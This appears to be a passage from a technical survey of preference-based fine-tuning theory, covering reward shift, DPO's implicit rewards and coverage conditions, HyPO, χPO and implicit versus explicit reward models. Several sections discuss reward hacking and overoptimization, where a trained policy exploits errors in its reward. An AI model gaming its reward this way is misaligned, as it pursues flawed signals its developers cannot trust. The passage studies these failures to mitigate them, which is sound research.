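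### Reward models on a changing policy

The relevant test of a reward model uses responses from the trained policy, and a random sample of unusual responses would be a weaker test. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) uses the term *reward shift* for the mismatch between the trained policy's responses and the earlier ones that supplied the preference data. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares the problem to selective inference in statistics, because the optimization selects the responses.

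*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) reports a direct test of this kind. A language model acting as a judge estimates the probability that an answer is correct, and this estimate is the reward for training Qwen3-1.7B. An answer key that the judge does not use shows whether each of the 25,600 answers in a run is correct. The answers change during training, and none were available when the researchers calibrated the judge.

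The judge's calibration error on these answers was 0.074, meaning that its predicted probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by about 7 percentage points on average. A more conventional judge built on the same network had an error of 0.141. The calibrated judge's average reward never exceeded the policy's true accuracy, and longer answers did not receive higher rewards. The reward slightly undervalued the new policy, which is safer than risking overoptimization.

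This result is good evidence that a trained network can remain accurate on responses outside its calibration data. It is weaker evidence about human preferences, because the judge assessed answers that are either right or wrong and probably relied on what it had learned in pretraining. The result also comes from one small policy, and stronger optimization might expose errors that this policy did not.

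*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) proposes a reward model that represents rewards through sparse, non-negative factors and tracks uncertainty about them. The paper reports that this model is less prone to overoptimization and more robust to distribution shift than ensembles and ordinary neural reward models. It also acknowledges that open-ended training may expose more varied and adaptive forms of reward hacking than its tests did.

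The test with the answer key was possible because checking a new answer took almost no effort. With human preferences, the same check requires new labels on the learned policy's responses. An offline learner does not have these labels, so it has to rely on last-layer covariance or disagreement among models. Neither can detect an error that all the candidate functions share.

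## Rewards defined by the policy, as in direct preference optimization

The reward models in the previous section are separate networks from the policy. Direct preference optimization (DPO) instead treats the policy's own probabilities as rewards, so choosing a policy class also determines the reward class.

### From a policy class to a reward class

With a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ towards a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the best policy for a reward $r$ is $\pi(y\mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}/Z(x)$, where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Rafailov and colleagues, who introduced DPO, solve this equation for the reward:

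$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels in comparisons. DPO chooses the policy whose log-ratio, the first term, makes the recorded preferences most probable. A policy class $\Pi$ thereby becomes a class of *implicit rewards*,

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{DPO}} = \Big\{\beta\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}} : \pi\in\Pi\Big\},$$

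up to a constant for each prompt.

The size of this reward class depends on the policy class $\Pi$. Suppose the reference policy gives every response a positive probability. If $\Pi$ contains every policy that does so, the reward class is unrestricted. If $\Pi$ consists of softmax policies $\pi(y)\propto e^{w^\top\phi(y)}$ and includes the reference policy, the implicit rewards are linear in the features $\phi$.

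The implicit reward has no upper limit on responses to which the reference policy assigns zero probability, because the log-ratio is infinite whenever $\pi$ gives such a response any probability. Jia and colleagues' guarantee for DPO excludes this case by assuming a bound on the log-ratio.

DPO's loss also does not determine how much probability the policy gives to unrecorded responses. Multiplying the probabilities of all recorded responses by the same factor below 1 lowers their implicit rewards equally, so the differences between those rewards, and therefore the loss, stay the same. The removed probability goes to responses outside the data. With $\beta = 0.1$, lowering the recorded rewards by only 0.01 moves 9.5% of the recorded responses' probability to unrecorded ones.

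### Global and local coverage

Song and colleagues compare DPO with the two-stage method usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which fits a reward model and then trains the policy to maximize the learned reward with a KL penalty. They call RLHF an online method because the policy generates new responses during training. The reward model scores these responses, so RLHF needs no new labels and is still offline in the sense used here.

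The analysis takes the reference policy as the data distribution and uses two coverage conditions. *Global coverage* requires $\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\le C_{\text{glo}}$ for every policy, prompt and response. *Local KL-ball coverage* bounds the same ratio by $C_{\varepsilon}$, but only for policies whose average KL divergence from the reference is at most $\varepsilon$.

DPO can fail without global coverage. In an example with three responses, the reference policy produces only $y_1$ and $y_2$, so the optimal policy $\pi^*$ for the KL-penalized objective never produces $y_3$. Another policy multiplies the probabilities of $y_1$ and $y_2$ under $\pi^*$ by $e^{-\gamma/\beta}$ and gives the remaining probability, $1-e^{-\gamma/\beta}$, to $y_3$. Its implicit reward is too low by exactly $\gamma$ on both $y_1$ and $y_2$, so its mean squared error on the data is only $\gamma^2$.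 But the reference never produces $y_3$, so the policy's KL divergence from the reference is infinite and its penalized objective is $-\infty$.

The loss is infinite because the penalty is infinite when the reference probability of $y_3$ is zero, and a language model with a softmax output never gives a response a probability of exactly zero. If the reference probability of $y_3$ were $10^{-40}$, moving 9.5% of the probability there at $\beta = 0.1$ would add about 0.85 to the penalty. The proof also assumes that DPO learns the level of the recorded rewards, which cannot be determined from comparisons. Without that assumption, a policy could put nearly all its probability on $y_3$ and still fit every comparison, however bad $y_3$ was. Song and colleagues prove a similar failure for identity preference optimization (IPO), which replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared loss.

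Global coverage is also sufficient. If the implicit reward has a mean squared error of at most $\varepsilon_{\text{r}}$ on the data, DPO's loss in the penalized objective is at most of order $C_{\text{glo}}\sqrt{\varepsilon_{\text{r}}}$. The proof bounds the loss by the error in the reward difference between a response from $\pi^*$ and one from the DPO policy. Replacing both responses with draws from the reference policy introduces a factor of $C_{\text{glo}}^2$ inside the square root. Comparing each policy with the reference separately, as in the earlier chi-square calculation, gives a bound of $2\sqrt{(C_{\text{glo}}-1)\,\varepsilon_{\text{r}}}$. For $C_{\text{glo}} = 100$, this reduces the factor multiplying $\sqrt{\varepsilon_{\text{r}}}$ from 100 to about 20.

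Neither version helps much with language models. If the class contains every policy that always gives the same answer, $C_{\text{glo}}$ is at least the number of possible answers, which is about $10^{94}$ for the 20-token answers considered earlier.

For RLHF, Song and colleagues assume that the reward model's outputs lie between $-R'$ and $R'$. The trained policy's KL divergence from the reference is then at most $2R'/\beta$, so local coverage at that radius is enough to limit the loss to at most order $C_{2R'/\beta}\sqrt{\varepsilon_{\text{r}}}$. Song and colleagues acknowledge that RLHF would fail in the same way if its reward model could give $y_3$ an unlimited reward, but designers commonly clip or normalize rewards.

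The local coefficient is never larger than the global one, but it can still be very large. With $R' = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the KL radius is 20, and an RLHF policy can make a response up to $e^{20}$ (about 485 million) times as probable as the reference policy does.

### Adding a KL penalty on new responses

Song and colleagues also propose hybrid preference optimization (HyPO), which adds RLHF's KL control to DPO. HyPO applies the DPO loss to the recorded comparisons and a KL penalty to responses sampled from the current policy. These responses need neither labels nor a reward model.

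In 2024 experiments on summarizing Reddit posts, HyPO raised the win rate, as judged by GPT-4, from 42.2% to 46.4% for a model with 1.4 billion parameters and from 44.4% to 50.5% for one with 2.8 billion. The KL divergence from the reference policy fell from 45 to 27 for the smaller model and from 69 to 49 for the larger one. RLHF with PPO, the standard algorithm, still had higher win rates.

In a test on general chat with Llama 3 8B, the length-controlled win rate on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark was 30.7% for HyPO, 28.4% for DPO and 26.0% for the original model. HyPO also penalized length in this test, so the KL penalty may not explain the whole difference. HyPO took 18 hours to train, compared with 3 for DPO.

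### A missing response that the comparisons cover

The failure of DPO with three responses relies on a policy class that can change the probability of $y_3$ freely. Song and colleagues give another example with three responses in which the policy class ties them together. The features are

$$\phi(y_1) = (1, 0),\qquad \phi(y_2) = (\tfrac12,\tfrac12),\qquad \phi(y_3) = (0,1).$$

All policies are softmax policies in these features, so the implicit rewards are linear. The reference policy is uniform over the three responses, but the data contain only $y_1$ and $y_2$.

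The example is meant to show DPO finding a best response that is missing from the data. But the printed true reward weights are $(10, 1)$, which give rewards of 10, 5.5 and 1 and make $y_3$ the worst response. Weights of $(1, 10)$ fit the text, because they give rewards of 1, 5.5 and 10. With these weights and enough comparisons, DPO learns that $y_2$ is better than $y_1$ by 4.5. Linearity implies that $y_3$ is better than $y_2$ by the same amount. At $\beta=1$, the resulting policy gives $y_3$ a probability of 98.9%, and the two responses in the data fall below their original probability of one third.

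The coverage coefficient of Zhan and colleagues is easy to compute here. Suppose $y_1$ and $y_2$ are equally common in the data, the data distribution is the baseline, and the target policy always gives $y_3$. All three responses lie on a line, and their second feature is enough to locate them. In the data, this feature has a mean of 1/4 and a standard deviation of 1/4, and its value for $y_3$ is 1, three standard deviations above the mean. The linear formula gives

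$$C^2 = \tfrac12\times 3^2 = 4.5,\qquad C = \sqrt{4.5}\approx 2.12.$$

The density ratio is infinite because the data never contain $y_3$. The coefficient also depends on how often each recorded response appears. If $y_2$ makes up only 1% of the data, the coefficient rises to about 14.

Song and colleagues check coverage with the raw features instead, using $\phi(y_3)^\top\Sigma_\mu^{-1}\phi(y_3)$ with $\Sigma_\mu = \mathbb{E}_\mu[\phi\phi^\top]$. This equals 10 for $y_3$, so both measures are finite. If we move the features of $y_3$ to $(0,2)$, the raw measure rises to 40 but stays finite, because the raw features of $y_1$ and $y_2$ still span the plane. The coefficient computed from the covariance of feature differences becomes infinite, because the comparisons vary only along the direction $(1,-1)$ and the difference between $y_3$ and the recorded responses no longer lies in that direction.

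The comparisons don't determine whether $y_3$ is the best or the worst response. The weights $(1,10)$ and $(-19,-10)$ both make $y_2$ better than $y_1$ by 4.5, so they predict the same labels. But the first set gives the three responses rewards of 1, 5.5 and 20, which makes $y_3$ the best, while the second gives them $-19$, $-14.5$ and $-20$, which makes it the worst. In the original example, adding the same number to both weights shifted all three rewards equally, because each response's features summed to 1. The features of $y_3$ are now $(0,2)$, which sum to 2, so the same change shifts its reward twice as much as the others.

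DPO would not reveal this ambiguity. Gradient descent changes the weights only along $(1,-1)$, so starting from the reference weights, it reaches implicit reward weights of $(-4.5, 4.5)$. These give $y_3$ a reward 13.5 higher than that of $y_1$, whichever set of weights is true.

### Experiments with and without shared features

Song and colleagues test such extrapolation in a simulation with 100 responses, each described by 16 features. The true reward is linear. The 10,000 comparisons involve only the first 50 responses, and the best response is among the other 50. With both DPO and an RLHF-style method, the best response becomes more probable during training, while the preferred responses in the data become less probable on average. Song and colleagues check that the raw features of the first 50 responses span all 16 dimensions. For 50 randomly drawn feature vectors, the feature differences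 would almost certainly also cover the best response.

A second simulation removes the features, so each of 500 responses has its own independent reward. The data again contain 10,000 comparisons, all among the first half of the responses. DPO raises the average probability of the unseen responses, even though the comparisons give no information about their rewards.

This rise depends on how the policy is parameterized and trained, because the total probability of the unseen responses does not affect DPO's loss. If each response had its own softmax score and all scores started equal, plain gradient descent would lower that total. Each update would raise one recorded response's score and lower another's by the same amount, without changing the unseen responses' scores. The sum of the exponentials of the recorded scores would grow, leaving less probability for the unseen responses.

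Researchers have often observed DPO lowering the probabilities of both preferred and rejected responses in the data. In the simulation with features, the lost probability moves to better responses, but in the one without features it moves to responses that may be arbitrarily bad. A fall in these probabilities therefore does not by itself show whether DPO is extrapolating well.

### χPO and a stronger penalty

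Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, change DPO so that data covering the target policy are enough. Their algorithm, χPO, replaces the implicit reward with

$$\beta\left(\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)$$

and clips reward differences to a fixed range. The new term corresponds to adding a chi-square penalty to the KL penalty. The KL part remains because it keeps every probability positive, which the conversion from policies to rewards requires.

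The chi-square term in the penalty makes it much harder for the policy to concentrate on a rare response. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\beta = 0.1$, the best policy under the KL penalty alone can make a response up to about $e^{10}$, or 22,000, times as probable as the reference policy does. Under the combined penalty, the limit is of order $1 + 1/\beta = 11$.

This penalty also provides pessimism without a confidence set. Let $\varepsilon$ be the root-mean-square error of the implicit reward on the data, and let $D$ be the learned policy's chi-square divergence from the reference. Errors in the reward can inflate the policy's apparent advantage by about $\varepsilon\sqrt D$, while the penalty subtracts an amount proportional to $\beta D$. Ignoring constants, the net effect is

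$$\varepsilon\sqrt D - \beta D \;\le\; \frac{\varepsilon^2}{4\beta},$$

however far the policy moves from the reference. A KL penalty offers no such protection, because it can grow as slowly as the logarithm of the density ratio.

If the policy class contains the optimal policy for the combined penalty and the implicit rewards are bounded, the loss relative to a target policy is at most of order

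$$\sqrt{\frac{C^{\pi_{\text{tar}}}\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}},\qquad C^{\pi_{\text{tar}}} = 1+\chi^2(\pi_{\text{tar}},\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

apart from factors that depend on the reward range. This requires a $\beta$ suited to the target's coverage, which a user does not know. With a $\beta$ chosen without that knowledge, the bound grows in proportion to $C^{\pi_{\text{tar}}}$ instead of its square root.

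An example with four responses shows the difference from DPO. A safe response has a reward of 1/2 and a probability of 1/2 under the reference distribution. Two rare responses each have a probability of $1/(2n)$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons. One has a reward of 1 and the other a reward of 0, but the learner does not know which is which. The fourth response is common and has a reward of 0. When $n$ is large, about 14% of datasets contain neither rare response, and the learner may then fit the wrong one of its two candidate reward functions.

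With $n = 1{,}000$ and $\beta = 1/\sqrt n\approx 0.032$, DPO then puts over 99.9% of the probability on the bad rare response and loses about 0.5 relative to the safe response. χPO puts about 0.8% on it and loses about 0.004. A larger $\beta$ would protect DPO from this mistake but would also keep more probability on the common bad response. Huang and colleagues prove that, for a problem of this kind, DPO's loss is at least of order $1/\log n$ with constant probability for every $\beta$, whereas χPO's loss shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$.

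In this example, DPO returns the same policy as RLHF with the same two candidate rewards and exact optimization, so both methods fail. The example supports a conjecture by Song and colleagues that RLHF with a KL penalty needs more than coverage of the target policy. Adding a supervised fine-tuning term to DPO does not fix the problem. The guarantees for that approach do not apply here because they require a convex reward class, and a class of two functions is not convex.

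Huang and colleagues compared χPO with DPO on the same summarization task, using a model with 1 billion parameters and GPT-4o as the judge.

| $\beta$ | Training epochs | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

The first row is a standard setting for DPO, and the difference between DPO and χPO there is within the margin of error. χPO's advantage is that it tolerates long training and weak penalties.

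However, χPO's guarantee requires response-space coverage. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques seem unable to give guarantees with coverage coefficients that reflect the structure of the reward class. In the three-response example, if the reference policy were the data distribution, χPO could never choose $y_3$, even though the comparisons and linearity determine $y_3$'s reward.

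The guarantee also depends on the Bradley-Terry model. Huang and colleagues construct two problems in which no reward function can represent the preferences, but the data cover the policy to be learned with a density ratio of at most 2. Every algorithm still has an expected error of at least 1/8 on one of them, however many comparisons it has.

### How the loss function affects the need for coverage

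Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025) analyse DPO, IPO and several variants together in *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*. They treat each policy's log-probabilities as a reward function. Their coverage coefficient $C$ depends on the policy class and is the squared-error measure from earlier, with a benchmark policy $\pi^*$ as the target. For DPO with Bradley-Terry labels, $\pi^*$ is the optimal KL-penalized policy.

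Suppose the learned policy's expected training loss is within $\epsilon$ of that of $\pi^*$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\Vert\hat\pi)\big]\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{\epsilon}{c}}+\sqrt{\frac{C\epsilon}{c}}+\frac{e^R}{2}\cdot\frac{C\epsilon}{c},$$

where $R$ bounds the differences in log-ratio between responses and $c$ measures the curvature of the loss function. For a given benchmark, changing the loss function does not change $C$. It changes $c$, and in the terms that contain $C$, halving the curvature has the same effect as doubling the coverage coefficient.

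For linear rewards, the paper states a sufficient condition on the raw features, which can hold in the example with features $(0,2)$ even though coverage is lacking. The general definition avoids this error because it centres the rewards.

The curvature of DPO's logistic loss shrinks exponentially with $R$, for the same reason that $\kappa$ grows in FREEHAND's guarantee. IPO's squared loss has constant curvature. Agarwal and colleagues trained a model with 770 million parameters on the summarization task and estimated $R$ and the curvature at the end of training. With the reference policy in the log-ratio, $R$ was about 73 for the logistic loss and 4.7 for the squared loss, and the curvatures were 0.00066 and 2.0. Since $e^{73}$ is about $10^{32}$, the bound is too loose to be useful for the logistic run. That run's summaries improved for about 2,000 steps and then deteriorated sharply, while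 the summaries from the squared-loss run kept their gains.

The squared loss makes a different realizability assumption, which is less plausible if labellers follow the Bradley-Terry model. It fits reward differences to $2P-1$, where $P$ is the probability of preferring one response to another. For three responses with Bradley-Terry rewards of 0, 1 and 2, the target difference is 0.46 for each neighbouring pair, which implies a difference of 0.92 between the two outer responses. The target for that outer pair is only 0.76, so no reward function fits all three pairs exactly. The squared loss therefore has better curvature but some misspecification, and it still did better in this experiment.

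### Implicit and explicit reward models

The bounds above limit how much a given reward error on the data can grow on other responses. A language model can define rewards in two ways that may fit the data equally well but extrapolate differently. An explicit reward model applies a linear function to the model's hidden representation of the prompt and response together, while an implicit one uses the log-ratio, as DPO does. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) investigates why implicit reward models usually rank new responses less accurately than explicit ones, even with the same initial model, data and loss.

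One proposed explanation is that an implicit model has to learn to generate good responses as well as recognize them. Razin and colleagues prove that this is unnecessary. The model can score every correct response above every incorrect one by a margin $\delta$ without raising the total probability of correct responses by more than a factor of $e^{\delta/\beta}$. With $\delta = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, this factor is about 22,000, so a total probability that starts at $10^{-20}$ can stay below $10^{-15}$.

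They confirm this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point of a graph once and return to the start. On new graphs, an implicit model distinguished correct from incorrect cycles with 99.3% accuracy, compared with 98.0% for an explicit model, but the implicit model generated no correct cycles.

Razin and colleagues conclude that implicit reward models rely more on a response's specific tokens than explicit reward models do. Raising the implicit reward of one response can leave a paraphrase's reward unchanged or even lower it. An explicit model's reward depends mainly on the hidden representation, which can be similar for two differently worded responses.

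The implicit and explicit reward models can differ in coverage even in a simple case. Suppose the responses to a single prompt are one word long and the hidden representations are frozen. The implicit model's softmax has a separate weight vector for each word, so its rewards form an unrestricted class over words, and a word missing from the data has an infinite coverage coefficient. The explicit model shares one weight vector across all words. If the representations of "good" and "great" differ only along directions in which the recorded answers vary, comparisons involving "good" can help determine the reward of "great" even when "great" is missing from the data.

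Razin and colleagues trained explicit and implicit reward models on general chat preferences, using six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. The explicit models were usually more accurate on paraphrased or translated responses, but the implicit models did as well or better on mathematics and code. The experiments measured how accurately the models ranked given pairs of responses and did not test policies trained to maximize the rewards. The results nevertheless fit Song and colleagues' hypothesis that HyPO still trails RLHF because a separately learned reward function may generalize better.
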